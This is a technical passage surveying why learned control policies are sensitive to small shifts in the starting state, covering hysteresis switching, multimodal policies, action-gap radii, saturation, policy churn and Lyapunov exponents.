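*Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) shows that the ability to jump, which continuous policies lack, is not enough to solve these tasks when sensor readings are noisy.

Their first task is the point on a circle. They trained a policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common method whose network outputs the mean and spread of a distribution over continuous actions. The reward was 0 at the target and fell to −1 at the opposite point. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, the point reached the target from two starts on either side of the opposite point. When it started exactly at the opposite point, it was still near there after four seconds.

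In the paper's second task, a vehicle moves forward at a constant speed and must pass an obstacle. A deep Q-network (DQN) chose the vehicle's sideways speed by estimating the value of each of five fixed speeds and picking the one with the highest value, so the policy could jump from one speed to another. With noise of 0.1 in the measured sideways position, the vehicle passed the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side of the centre, but crashed when it started at the centre.

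The vehicle crashed because noise can make it misjudge which side of the boundary it is on, so it turns left, then right, and the turns cancel. Suppose a policy moves sideways at full speed, 1 or −1, according to the sign of its reading, and each reading is off by a uniformly random amount of up to 0.1 either way. At a true distance of 0.02 from the boundary, the reading has the correct sign 60% of the time, so the average sideways speed is only 0.2. Anywhere within 0.1 of the boundary, the average speed is 10 times the distance from it. On average, then, noise turns the jump into a continuous policy with a slope of 10, which has the same weakness at the centre.

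How serious this is depends on the noise. If the errors are independent and each reading moves the vehicle 0.01 sideways, it typically wanders out of the strip within about 20 readings. But errors that alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 can keep it in the strip indefinitely.

de Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *MultiHyRL*, observed both kinds of failure in one agent. They used PPO to train a simulated vehicle that sees nearby obstacles in an overhead image. Without noise, it got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starts, which they attribute to the continuity of the policy. With noise that changed sign at every time step, it dithered and got stuck from many more. This was a demanding test, since alternating errors are close to the worst case for dithering.

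### Remembering which way to go

Both papers fix the problem with hysteresis, a switching rule with memory. A thermostat works this way: it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so small fluctuations around 20 have no effect. The 2022 method has seven steps:

1. Train an ordinary policy on the whole task.
2. Find its critical points, the states from which tiny shifts in opposite directions lead to trajectories that stay on opposite sides.
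3. Split the state space in two along these points.
4. Treat the trained policy's behaviour in each half as a separate policy, such as "go clockwise" and "go anticlockwise".
5. Run each policy backwards in time from near the critical points, and add the states it reaches to its half. The two regions now overlap.
6. Retrain each policy on its enlarged region.
7. Add a variable q that records which policy is active. It changes only when the measured state leaves the active policy's region.

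On the circle, half a second of backward simulation gave one region from 0 to 1.13π and another from 0.87π to 2π. A point at π now keeps moving in the direction q specifies, and by the time noise could change q, the point is well away from π. With noise of 0.1, the point reached the target from all five starts tested, including π, for both initial values of q. In the obstacle task, the vehicle also got past the obstacle from all five starts.

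For the obstacle task, de Priester and colleagues show that the overlap is at least 0.11 wide and conclude that this protects against noise of 0.1. That seems too small if errors can go either way. Two readings of the same position could then differ by 0.2, so only an overlap wider than 0.2 would rule out repeated switching. The overlap on the circle, about 0.82 radians, easily meets this stricter condition. The obstacle runs succeeded, but a measured minimum overlap of 0.11 doesn't guarantee success under every pattern of errors.

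The 2024 version handles several obstacles by adding a second variable that records which obstacle the vehicle is avoiding. Its designers trained it with one obstacle and tested it with eight and ten. It reached the target from every tested start under four conditions: no noise, position errors of 0.2, heading errors of 0.3, and smaller errors in both. Without noise, its paths were usually slightly longer than those of the ordinary policy. The obstacles were far enough apart that the vehicle had only one in view at a time, and the tests did not include blur or other image faults.

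The two sets of results are therefore compatible. If a continuous policy passes the obstacle on the left from some starts and on the right from others, there is at least one start from which it hits the obstacle or stops in front of it. A discontinuous policy without memory avoids this when readings are accurate, but when they are noisy it can keep switching between sides, which memory prevents by letting the agent stick to the side it chose.

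Memory helps only if it can switch abruptly. A recurrent network carries numbers over from one step to the next, but it usually updates them with a continuous function and starts every episode with the same values. The position at any later time is then still a continuous function of the starting state, so the rubber-band argument applies and the policy still fails from some starting state.

Hysteresis doesn't remove sensitivity to the starting state either. If q begins at 0, the point goes around the circle in opposite directions from starts just below and just above 1.13π. Any deterministic controller that brings the point close to the target from every start by a fixed deadline must have such a split somewhere. Hysteresis puts the split where both directions lead to the target, and it prevents noise from repeatedly reversing the decision.

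Control engineers use the same idea in controllers that involve no learning. Berkane and colleagues design a controller that switches between heading for the target and sliding around an obstacle. They prove that it brings a point safely to the target from every obstacle-free start among any number of separate ellipsoidal obstacles. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) uses a two-valued memory to steer a vehicle around an obstacle towards the source of a signal.

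### Networks that can represent a jump

An agent that chooses between routes also needs a network that can represent them separately. In *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts*, Tang and Hauser (2018) compared two ways to learn from a large set of precomputed optimal trajectories. One was a single network that predicted the best trajectory for a new start. The other was a mixture of experts, in which a classifier picks one of several networks to make the prediction. They grouped similar trajectories, for example by final angle, and trained one expert on each group. A feedback controller then followed the predicted trajectory.

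| Task | Success with a single network | Success with a mixture of experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 71.7% | 99.8% |
| Driving a car to a set position and heading | 67.3% | 99.75% |
| Flying a quadcopter, no obstacles | 100% | 100% |

The pendulum can reach the upright position by turning either way, so its final angle can differ by a full turn. Near the boundary between these solutions, the single network predicted a final angle in between, where the pendulum isn't upright. The mixture sometimes picked the wrong expert there, but this did little harm because both solutions were almost equally good. When the quadcopter had to avoid a ball with a radius of 1 to 5 units, the single network's trajectories cut into the ball by 0.315 units on average at their deepest point, compared with 0.043 for the mixture.

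Training the classifier and experts further as one system reduced the prediction error on the pendulum, but successes fell from 998 out of 1,000 to between 896 and 969, depending on the training procedure. The classifier sometimes assigned a trajectory to the wrong expert, which then learned to average the two solutions. An average can be numerically close to both trajectories and still reach neither goal, so a low prediction error is a poor guide to safety near a boundary.

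MUPO applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Its policy is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of bell-shaped distributions over actions. The weights change continuously with the state, but the action jumps when a different component becomes the most probable. Zou and colleagues limit how sharply the network's output can change with the state, so that it learns two separate routes instead of one very steep transition. They also change the training objective, because a policy trained with a standard one tends to settle on a single good route. Early in training, MUPO adds a term that penalises the policy for giving little probability to actions with high estimated value.

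Later work has extended multimodal policies, which can favour several distinct actions at once. In *Categorical Policies*, Islam and Huber (2025) have the agent draw a discrete mode first and then a continuous action suited to it. Their policies learned faster than standard Gaussian ones on simulated control tasks. Islam and Huber credit this to better exploration, but faster learning is little evidence of safety near a boundary. In *Composite Gaussian Processes Flows for Learning Discontinuous Multimodal Policies*, Wang, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025) study imitation learning when the number of good actions changes with the state. For example, a robot might be able to grasp a chair in four places at one angle but only one at another. Their model can add or drop options as the chair turns, whereas a mixture with a fixed number of components cannot.

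Li (2026) argues in *Safe Score Matching* that safety can create several distinct good actions, because an agent must pursue reward in some states and return to safety in others. Li finds that policies with a single Gaussian often settle on a worse action, and instead uses a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Zou and colleagues note that finding the most probable action with such a model can take a lot of computation.

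*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) keeps the Gaussian mixture and adds a safety filter that searches for a safe trajectory with high probability under the mixture. In autonomous parking tests, this method reached the goal more often than filtering only the most likely option or filtering every option separately and choosing the best result.

An agent that can represent two routes may still switch between them. If it samples a route again at every step, it can alternate between left and right even with perfect sensors. Tang and Hauser's method avoids this by choosing a whole trajectory at the start and following it, so the plan serves as a memory of which route was chosen.

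### Policies that mirror left and right

Symmetry can also leave an agent stuck, even if its policy can be discontinuous. Robots often have matching left and right sides, so developers can speed up training by requiring the policy to respond to a mirrored state with the mirrored action. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) describes what happens in a neutral state, one that is its own mirror image. A humanoid robot standing with its feet together can't lift its left foot, because the rule would require it to lift its right foot in the same state. It could jump with both legs, but it would land in another neutral state unless something in the environment broke the symmetry.

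On the circle, mirroring reverses the direction of motion. The opposite point is its own mirror image, so the policy's output there must equal its own negative and is therefore zero. A random policy can avoid this while still treating the two sides equally by lifting each foot half the time. If the developers replace the random choice with its average, the robot is stuck again.

Abreu and colleagues point out that the problem also affects states near a neutral one, because neural networks are continuous and generalise between similar inputs. They address this by not enforcing symmetry in a region around the neutral states, so that the robot can learn to start with a particular foot.

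Sevincel (2026), in *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner*, encounters both obstructions in a network that plans paths around obstacles in three dimensions. The planner describes each problem relative to the line from start to goal, so that it doesn't have to relearn the same path for every location and direction. This leaves the rotation of the scene around that line undetermined, and fixing it requires a rule that assigns a perpendicular direction to every possible line direction. The hairy ball theorem implies that no continuous rule can do this. If the scene looks the same after half a turn around the line, even a discontinuous rule based only on the scene cannot distinguish the two orientations.

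In this case, the practical downside was small. Using the start-to-goal line raised the share of collision-free paths from 14.6% to 51.1%, while three ways of handling the remaining rotation each added less than one percentage point.

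## How do discrete and continuous actions differ in what to expect?

When an agent picks from a finite list of actions, a small shift in the starting state usually doesn't change its choice, but occasionally leads to a completely different action. An agent that sets the force of a motor almost always changes its action in response to such a shift, though usually only slightly. The two can still behave similarly, because many trained motor policies mostly use full force in one direction or the other.

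### Regions and borders

Agents with discrete actions often use a Q-network, like the one that de Priester and colleagues trained to steer a vehicle around an obstacle. A greedy policy always picks the action with the highest estimated value, and it divides the state space into regions, each with a single action. The vehicle steered left in one region and right in another, and the two regions met in front of the obstacle.

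A policy with discrete actions divides the states into regions that each have one action, so a small shift changes the action only if it crosses a border. The action then jumps, however small the shift is. With a game controller, the size of the jump isn't defined, because there is no natural distance between "fire" and "left". The vehicle's sideways speeds were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so each switch changed the speed by at least 0.5. If a shift of one millimetre causes the switch, the speed changes by at least 500 per metre of shift, and if a micrometre causes it, by at least 500,000. No Lipschitz constant limits this ratio for every pair of states. It is more useful to measure the distance to the nearest border and how much crossing it affects the outcome.

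Giving neighbouring states the same action also leaves the difference between them uncorrected. Suppose the agent in the unstable system x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) can push only with −0.3 or +0.3, and always pushes towards zero. From any start within 0.3 of zero, x stays within 0.3. Starts at 0.100 and 0.101 get the same first 16 actions, while the gap between them grows by 20% a step. After those actions, the two states are −0.0048 and 0.0137. They are now on opposite sides of zero, so the next pushes have opposite signs and leave them 0.58 apart. The policy u = −0.5x, which can use a push of any size, would have brought them together.

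### How far the state can move before the choice changes

Rachelson and Lagoudakis show that the chosen action cannot change if the state moves by less than g/(2L). Here g is the action gap, meaning the best action's lead in value over the second best, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the action values. The bound holds because moving the state by a distance d shrinks that lead by at most 2Ld. With g = 0.2 and L = 5, the safe radius is 0.02, or two centimetres if the state is a position in metres.

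To predict what a trained agent will do, we must calculate g and L from its network's estimates, even if those estimates are inaccurate. A wide gap alone does not make the choice safer, because multiplying all the values by 10 also multiplies both g and L by 10, which leaves the radius unchanged.

L is hard to find. If the true constant is 5 but multiplying the layers' bounds gives 10,000, the guaranteed radius drops from two centimetres to ten micrometres. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, avoid this problem by using a type of network whose constant is at most 1 by design. They prove that the chosen action stays the same if the input changes by less than half the margin between the two highest scores, which is the formula above with L = 1. They measure distance by the largest change in any single input. If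 pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1, every pixel can change by nearly 0.05 at once without affecting the action.

*CROP* (2021) instead averages the action values over random noise added to the input, which limits how steeply they can change. For values between 0 and 1, the radius is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(Q₁) − Φ⁻¹(Q₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Q₁ and Q₂ are the two highest averaged values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 with a σ of 0.1 give a radius of 0.025. Replacing Q₂ with the third-highest value gives how far the state can move before the agent might pick an action outside its current top two. More noise gives a larger radius for the same averaged values, but it tends to shrink the differences between them.

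*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains the agent to widen the gap directly. It also points out that the action the network ranks first may not be the best one, so a large radius guarantees a consistent choice but not a correct one.

These radii apply to a single decision. After the starting state is shifted, the distance between the original and shifted runs changes at every step. The two runs are guaranteed to take the same actions only while that distance stays below the current state's radius.

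### What a flip costs

Suppose a robot is in state s, where action a is best, but a faulty reading places it in s′, a distance d away, where b is best. Each action's value differs by at most Ld between the two states, so if the action values are accurate, b is worse than a by at most 2Ld in s. In the example with g = 0.2 and L = 5, a reading that is off by 0.03 can change the robot's choice, and the value of the action it takes is then 0.2 to 0.3 lower than that of the best action.

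If the robot really is in s′, switching to b is the right decision. Staying with a would give up to 2Ld less return than b, while the best possible return changes by at most Ld between the two states. Switching actions after a tiny shift in the starting state is therefore not a concern if the values are accurate.

If the agent's value estimates can each be off by up to e, an arbitrarily small shift in the state can make it switch to an action that is worse than the best one by as much as 2e. With e = 0.5, a shift of one micrometre could lower the expected return by 1.0 in a single decision. If the agent makes such mistakes at every step, the total loss can reach 2e/(1 − gamma), which is 100 at a gamma of 0.99.

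The 2Ld bound also covers only one misreading, whereas noise made de Priester and colleagues' vehicle turn left and right repeatedly until it crashed. A wrong turn does almost no harm far from the obstacle because the vehicle has time to correct it. L is very large close to the obstacle, where a few centimetres can determine whether the vehicle passes or crashes.

### Drawing actions from probabilities

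An agent can also draw its action from probabilities that change gradually with the state, as it did in the two-goal task with an entropy bonus. A common rule, softmax, makes an action's probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ has the same role as the bonus's weight λ. With two actions, shifting the starting state by d changes the probabilities by at most Ld/(2τ). The table uses L = 5 and d = 0.01.

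| Temperature τ | Chance of picking the better action when the gap is 0.2 | Largest change in probability from the shift, in any state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 88% | 24 percentage points |
| 0.01 | Over 99.99% | 99 percentage points |

As with the entropy bonus, a smoother response means more wrong choices, and only the probabilities change smoothly, not the actions. Suppose two runs use the same random numbers, matched so that their actions agree as often as possible, and the shift changes the action probabilities by one percentage point at each step. The runs still have a 63% chance of taking different actions at least once in 100 steps.

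### Networks that output a force

With continuous actions, the network outputs either the action itself or the centre of a distribution from which the agent samples it. The action therefore changes continuously with the state, at a rate no greater than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

This product can be much larger than the true factor. For example, if the first layer multiplies one input by 3 and another by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies the first result by 0 and the second by 4, the product is 3 × 4 = 12, but the true factor is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The true factor would be 12 only if both layers stretched the same direction the most.

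The outputs of a Q-network are Lipschitz too. The greedy policy jumps only because the agent then picks the action with the largest output.

Many policies keep a motor command within its limits by passing it through tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. Large inputs all give nearly the same action, which is called saturation. For example, tanh(3) is about 0.995 and tanh(4) is about 0.999 (*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient*, 2026). The slope of tanh at an output of a is 1 − a², which is 0.19 at an output of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99 (Shamass, *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, 2026).

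A saturated policy can therefore behave like the steering policy that went from full lock on one side to full lock on the other within two millimetres. For example, if the action is tanh(300x), where x is an offset in metres, it is −0.995 at 1 cm to the left, +0.995 at 1 cm to the right, and practically constant beyond 2 cm on either side. If starting positions vary by several centimetres, the policy in effect has only two outputs, −1 and +1.

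Saturation can be a by-product of training. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) attributes it mainly to aggressive exploration. A high learning rate quickly pushes the network's weights to values where tanh is flat, and large actions make the aircraft oscillate, which makes the updates larger. In the flat regions the slope was below 0.001, so very little of the training signal reached the weights.

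How much a policy saturates varies widely. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often action components exceeded 0.95 in absolute value in simulated robot tasks. For a humanoid in a U-shaped maze, they did so 0.7% of the time with one training method and 92.3% with another. For a four-legged robot in a large maze, the same two methods gave 24% and 30%. So the task alone does not determine whether a policy acts like a switch between extreme values.

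A high share of extreme actions also does not mean that a policy switches well. Shamass trained agents on the double integrator, where a block must come to rest at its target as soon as possible and full force is always best. Standard SAC averaged 31.6 steps, compared with 30.3 for the best controller, although only 32% of its actions were above 0.9 in size. Shamass then changed the training to counteract the flattening effect of tanh. In one version, 99% of actions were above 0.9, but the block reached its target from only 2% of starts because the policy no longer switched when it should. A policy that always outputs +1 is completely saturated, but it never switches and its Lipschitz constant is zero.

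### Learned bang-bang control

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, investigated why trained agents so often use extreme actions. Optimal control theory offers an explanation for tasks in which a motor's force, u, affects the motion linearly. Let m be how much a unit of force in the positive direction improves the future return. If the task doesn't penalise force, the agent maximises m × u, so the best force is the largest available in the direction of m's sign. If the penalty is |u|, the best force is zero while m is between −1 and 1, and full force in the same direction otherwise. If the penalty is u², the best force is m/2 up to the motor's limit, so it changes gradually with m. Many benchmark tasks don't penalise force, so we should expect a well-trained agent's actions to jump between extremes.

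To test this, Seyde and colleagues replaced the usual Gaussian policy with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum action for each motor. They used four training methods on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tasks. The two-action policies generally scored about as well as the Gaussian ones. The exceptions included a task in which a cart swings up a pole and balances it. The reward in that task penalises force, and a policy that can only push at full strength continually incurs the penalty while balancing the pole.

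The Gaussian policies could output any force but mostly used extremes, especially on the Finger, Walker and Quadruped tasks. On the cart task, they swung the pole up with extreme forces and then balanced it with forces near zero. Exploration might explain part of the two-action policies' success, since constant full force takes an agent to more places. The team therefore also trained two-action policies to imitate trained Gaussian policies. These policies did well on every task except Humanoid, which suggests that the intermediate forces mattered little.

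Seyde and colleagues then ran both kinds of policy with delayed, noisy, frozen or missing sensor readings and with less frequent control. Scores fell by similar amounts. They suggest that the robot's mechanics smooth out the switching. If a motor pushes a 1 kg mass with a force of 1 newton in the wrong direction for one step of 20 milliseconds, the position at the end of the step differs by only 0.4 millimetres and the velocity by 4 cm/s. The tests did not include shifted starts, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a jump in force changes the path only slightly, at least at first.

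The smoothing is weaker if the action sets a velocity. Moving at 1 m/s in the opposite direction for 20 milliseconds puts the robot 4 cm from where it would have been. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) found that extreme actions worked poorly on a simulated arm with velocity control, and that the agent performed well once it could choose among finer levels.

Discrete actions also scale to robots with many motors. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2022) uses a network to estimate a separate value for each motor's options, then averages these to get the value of the whole action. With two options for each of 38 motors, the network outputs 76 numbers instead of one for each of about 275 billion combinations. This method matched leading continuous-action methods. But each motor has its own borders between options. If a small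 shift had a 1% chance of flipping each motor independently, at least one of the 38 would flip 32% of the time. Real motors are not independent, but a robot with many motors will usually have some close to switching.

Later results still favour extreme actions on some tasks. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) compares several methods on eight tasks. A two-action policy scored highest on both Walker tasks, reaching 738 on Walker Run against 713 for the paper's own nine-level method. The nine-level method did better on other tasks, such as Cheetah Run, where it scored 788 against 648. The methods were also trained differently, so these scores do not isolate the benefit of finer control.

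### Shorter time steps and smaller gaps

The more often an agent acts, the less each action matters, because an action held for a very short time barely changes the reward or the next state. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) prove in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that if the value function is smooth, the values of all actions in a state differ by an amount proportional to the time step.

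In the task with goals at −1 and +1, a point that starts at x = 0.3 and moves at speed 1 reaches the nearer goal in 0.7 seconds. If it goes the wrong way for one step and then turns back, it loses two steps of time. The gap between the two directions is therefore 0.2 with a step of 0.1 seconds and 0.02 with a step of 0.01 seconds. A network whose estimates can be off by up to 0.05 will always rank the directions correctly in the first case but may get them wrong in the second.

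Each mistake also wastes less time, but the agent has more chances to make one. Moving the wrong way for a tenth of a second wastes 0.2 seconds, whether that is one decision or ten. The safe radius becomes less informative too. In this task L is 1, so g/(2L) equals the length of the time step, which is 0.01 in the second case, even though the border is 0.3 away. The formula allows for the two values moving in opposite directions, but here they rise and fall almost together.

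Tallec and colleagues found that DDPG, a method that trains a continuous policy using a Q-network, performed worse on two simulated walking robots as the time steps got shorter. On a pendulum, its results became more variable. Their method estimates the value of the state separately from the advantage of each action, and divides the advantage by the time step so that the differences between actions do not vanish. It performed reasonably at every time step tested on the pendulum and two walking robots. On a third robot, the results still depended on the time step.

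Some gaps in return do not shrink as actions get shorter. Tallec and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can swing straight up from some states but needs an extra swing from others, and they describe the optimal value as discontinuous at the boundary. If the reward is continuous and discounted, the maximum theorem argument implies that the optimal value can change steeply there but cannot jump. A trained policy's return still can. Near such a boundary, a few wrong actions can make an extra swing necessary, even if each lasts only a millisecond.

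Across eight tasks, Nooranbakht and colleagues found that the estimated action values of a motor's nine force levels typically differed by only 0.5% to 2.9% of their mean. These estimates are running averages over many states, so the differences in individual states can be larger. For example, a force that is best in half the states and worst in the other half would have a middling average.

### Policy churn

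If many gaps are small, a slight change in the network should flip many choices. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured this on Atari games in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) by comparing a network before and after a single training update. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states with one agent and 6% with another. Over 50 practitioners had guessed how many updates it would take to change 10% of the choices, and their median guess was 1,000.

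Late in training on Pong, about 5% of the agent's choices still changed with every update, even though the score had levelled off. If such changes were independent, two versions of the agent one update apart would have only a 0.6% chance of making the same 100 decisions in a row. The path from a single start may therefore depend on exactly when training stopped, which matters when comparing the paths from two neighbouring starts.

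Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. Actions with identical effects were not the main cause, because most switches were between actions with different effects. Keeping the training data fixed made little difference. Small gaps between action values do seem to contribute, since a training method that artificially widens them reduced churn substantially. Replacing the deep network with a linear function of fixed features also reduced it substantially. The researchers conclude that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state.

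Churn comes from changes to the weights rather than the state, but it is still relevant to sensitivity to the start, because an action flips whenever the values change by more than the gap, whatever the cause. If moving the start changed the values as much as one update does, we could expect a similar share of flips. Schaul and colleagues did not test this.

Churn has benefits during training, because an agent whose preferred actions keep changing tries more things. In many games, Schaul and colleagues' agents learned well without deliberate random actions, but performance often collapsed when the team also removed most of the churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports that reducing churn improved learning, because changes in the values and the policy otherwise amplify each other. The two findings are compatible because most churn appears to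 be unnecessary. In Schaul and colleagues' tests, an agent that updated its behaviour only once every 1,000 training updates kept most of the exploration benefit.

Policies with continuous actions might change more gradually from update to update. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) assumes this when explaining why results varied so much in its experiments with robot actions divided into 256 options. Schaul and colleagues suggest that random policies might also change more smoothly, but one of their preliminary results hints at high churn in some of those agents too.

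### Is jitter a sign of a problem?

Trained agents often switch rapidly between actions for no visible reason. In the game Breakout, an early DQN agent kept moving its paddle back and forth while the ball was far away. Researchers disagree about whether this matters.

The agent may jitter simply because it usually isn't penalized for doing so. Constant trembling would waste an animal's energy and risk injury, but a game-playing agent usually faces neither problem, and "do nothing" is just another action in its list. If the paddle has plenty of time to get into position, all the actions have the same value, so tiny details of the screen determine which one the agent picks. If this explanation is right, jitter should fade when movement matters. The paddle does seem to move more steadily as the ball approaches, although this is an impression from videos.

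The opposing view is that jitter is a sign of unstable value estimates. If one slightly different pixel changes the agent's action, the network is ranking the actions differently in nearly identical states, and it may do the same where the choice matters. Game-playing agents can fail when their input is deliberately changed by amounts too small for a person to notice, so the sensitivity is not limited to harmless situations. Stronger agents also seem to jitter less. During training, jitter could make it harder to work out which of many actions earned a reward.

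These accounts can both be right about the same agent. Unstable value estimates make the agent switch between actions, which is harmless where the actions' true values are equal but leads to harmful mistakes where they differ. The harm depends on how much the true values differ in the states where the agent switches, and this can't be determined from the network's own estimates.

In a simulator, we could measure that gap directly by saving the state just before a flip, restarting from it many times with each of the two actions, letting the policy continue and comparing the average returns. With short time steps, a single action may make too little difference to detect, so we might have to hold each action for half a second. The flip is harmless if the average returns are equal, but a clear difference would mean the agent sometimes ranks the actions wrongly.

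Existing evidence is less direct. In the 2024 experiments, Seyde and colleagues subtracted a penalty for large actions from the reward. The agents moved more smoothly, and their scores on the original task hardly fell, as we would expect if most of the rapid movement had little effect on the score. In the 2021 experiments, however, penalties lowered the score on the Quadruped task and made the gaits only slightly more robust to sensor faults. Training with a penalty also changes the value estimates, so neither result cleanly distinguishes the two accounts.

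A cleaner test would add hysteresis without changing the trained network, so that the agent keeps its previous action unless another one leads by a set margin. If the jitter stops and the score stays the same, the switching was unnecessary, but if the score falls, at least some of it was useful. For example, an agent that can only push at full strength has to alternate between left and right to keep a pole balanced. For random switching, Tallec and colleagues prove that as time steps get shorter, the path approaches the one that the average effect of the actions would produce.

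## Why do small differences grow or shrink over time?

A shift in the starting state changes the first action, and the closed loop then determines whether the difference grows or shrinks. In the system x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), the loop multiplied every difference by the same factor at each step. Differences shrank under the firm policy, where the factor was 0.7, and grew under the gentle one, where it was 1.1. In a walking robot, the factor changes from moment to moment and depends on the direction of the shift, so we can bound it by its largest possible value or average it.

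### The worst case

Suppose two copies of a system are a distance d apart. If both took the same action, their next states would be at most L_s × d apart, where L_s is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the state. Their actions differ by at most L_π × d, where L_π is the policy's constant. This adds at most L_a × L_π × d, where L_a measures how strongly the action affects the next state. After one step, the distance is therefore at most L × d, with

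L = L_s + L_a × L_π

The same argument applies to every later step, so after t steps the distance is at most Lᵗ × d. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* requires this constant L, multiplied by gamma, to stay below 1.

For a deep network, the bound is usually far higher than the actual growth. If multiplying the layers' constants gives an L_π of 10,000, and the other two constants are 1, the bound means a difference of 0.0001 could grow to 1 in a single step. At the average growth rate for a simulated walking robot, the same increase takes about 58 steps.

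The bound treats every correction by the policy as if it widened the gap. It also uses the steepest slope found anywhere, even if the system rarely goes there. The system x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)), which had a jagged return in an earlier example, has a slope of 4 at x = 0 but zero at x = 0.5. Over ten steps, the bound allows a difference to grow by a factor of about a million, whereas the typical factor is about 1,000. Robots that touch things are an extreme case. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that contacts can make the dynamics' Lipschitz constant so high that such bounds become weak.

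The bound also assumes that the difference always points in the direction that grows fastest. Suppose odd steps double differences in position and halve differences in velocity, while even steps do the reverse. Every difference returns to its original size after two steps, but the bound grows by a factor of 4.

Harder and Peitz give an example in which differences can grow in the worst case but usually shrink. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step raises it to the power 1.5. Near 1, differences grow by up to 50% a step, so L is 1.5. But every start below 1 moves towards 0, where differences shrink. For starts at 0.50 and 0.51, the bound after ten steps is 0.58, while the actual difference is about 10⁻¹⁷. Harder and Peitz also construct a system that grows at exactly the worst-case rate until it reaches its limit, so improving the bound requires information about where the system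 goes, as well as L.

### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ, averages the growth along an actual trajectory. If a tiny initial difference d₀ has become dₜ after t steps, then

λ = the limit of (1/t) × ln(dₜ/d₀)

where d₀ first shrinks towards zero and t then goes to infinity. The order matters. If the states stay within bounds and we fix d₀, the ratio dₜ/d₀ eventually stops growing, and dividing its logarithm by an ever larger t gives at most zero. Shrinking d₀ first keeps the difference small for as long as we want to observe it.

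After t steps, a small initial difference d₀ becomes roughly d₀ × exp(λt), so it grows if the exponent λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. The firm policy has a λ of ln 0.7, or about −0.36, and the gentle one has a λ of ln 1.1, or about 0.095. When the factor varies from step to step, λ is the average of the factor's logarithm. A loop that alternately multiplies differences by 3 and by 0.3 has a negative λ, even though its worst-case constant is 3, because each pair of steps multiplies differences by 0.9.

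Unlike the Lipschitz constant, the Lyapunov exponent does not depend on whether we measure the state in metres or millimetres. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (Skokos, 2008) points out that this holds only in the limit of infinite time, and that finite-time estimates do depend on how we measure distance.

A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as its state has dimensions. As the system runs, a small ball of starting states around the original one becomes an ellipsoid, and each exponent gives the average growth rate of one of its axes. The sum of the exponents is the growth rate of its volume. With two exponents of 0.16 and −0.5, a small disc gets 17% longer and 39% narrower at each step. After 20 steps, it is about 25 times its original length but has only about a thousandth of its original area.

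Young and Pugeault use the two numbers to classify closed loops:

| Maximal exponent | Sum of exponents | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | Negative | Stable: nearby trajectories converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic: nearby trajectories separate but stay in a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable: nearby trajectories separate without such a limit |

Trajectories can separate exponentially in a bounded region only if something keeps bringing them back together. Skokos describes this as stretching and folding. The system 4x(1 − x) stretches the lower half of its range over the whole range, then folds the upper half back on top of it. Small differences double on average at each step, so λ is ln 2, but x stays between 0 and 1.

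The table is a rule of thumb and can misclassify systems. The system 4x(1 − x) is a standard example of chaos, but its only exponent is positive, so the sum is also positive and the table classifies it as unstable. A system that multiplies one coordinate by 1.1 and another by 0.5 has a positive exponent and a negative sum, so the table classifies it as chaotic, even though its first coordinate grows without limit. We therefore have to check separately that the states stay bounded. A bounded system with a positive exponent still may not be chaotic, since Wang and colleagues note that the exponent can come from an unstable resting point. For example, with the gentle policy and the state limited to between −1 and 1, the exponent at exactly zero is 0.095, although every other start drifts to one of the limits and stays there.

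### Estimating the exponents

The obvious test is to run two simulations from slightly different starts and measure how far apart they end up. This fails for a chaotic system, because the gap soon reaches the size of the region and stops growing. The standard method, which Skokos traces to work by Benettin and colleagues and others, keeps shrinking the gap back to its original size:

1. Run the policy from a starting state, without random actions.
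2. Add a copy whose state differs by a tiny amount, such as 0.0001.
3. Run both for a few steps, measure the new distance, and record the logarithm of the growth factor.
4. Move the copy back to a distance of 0.0001 from the original, in the direction in which it now lies.
5. Repeat many times, add up the logarithms and divide by the total number of steps.

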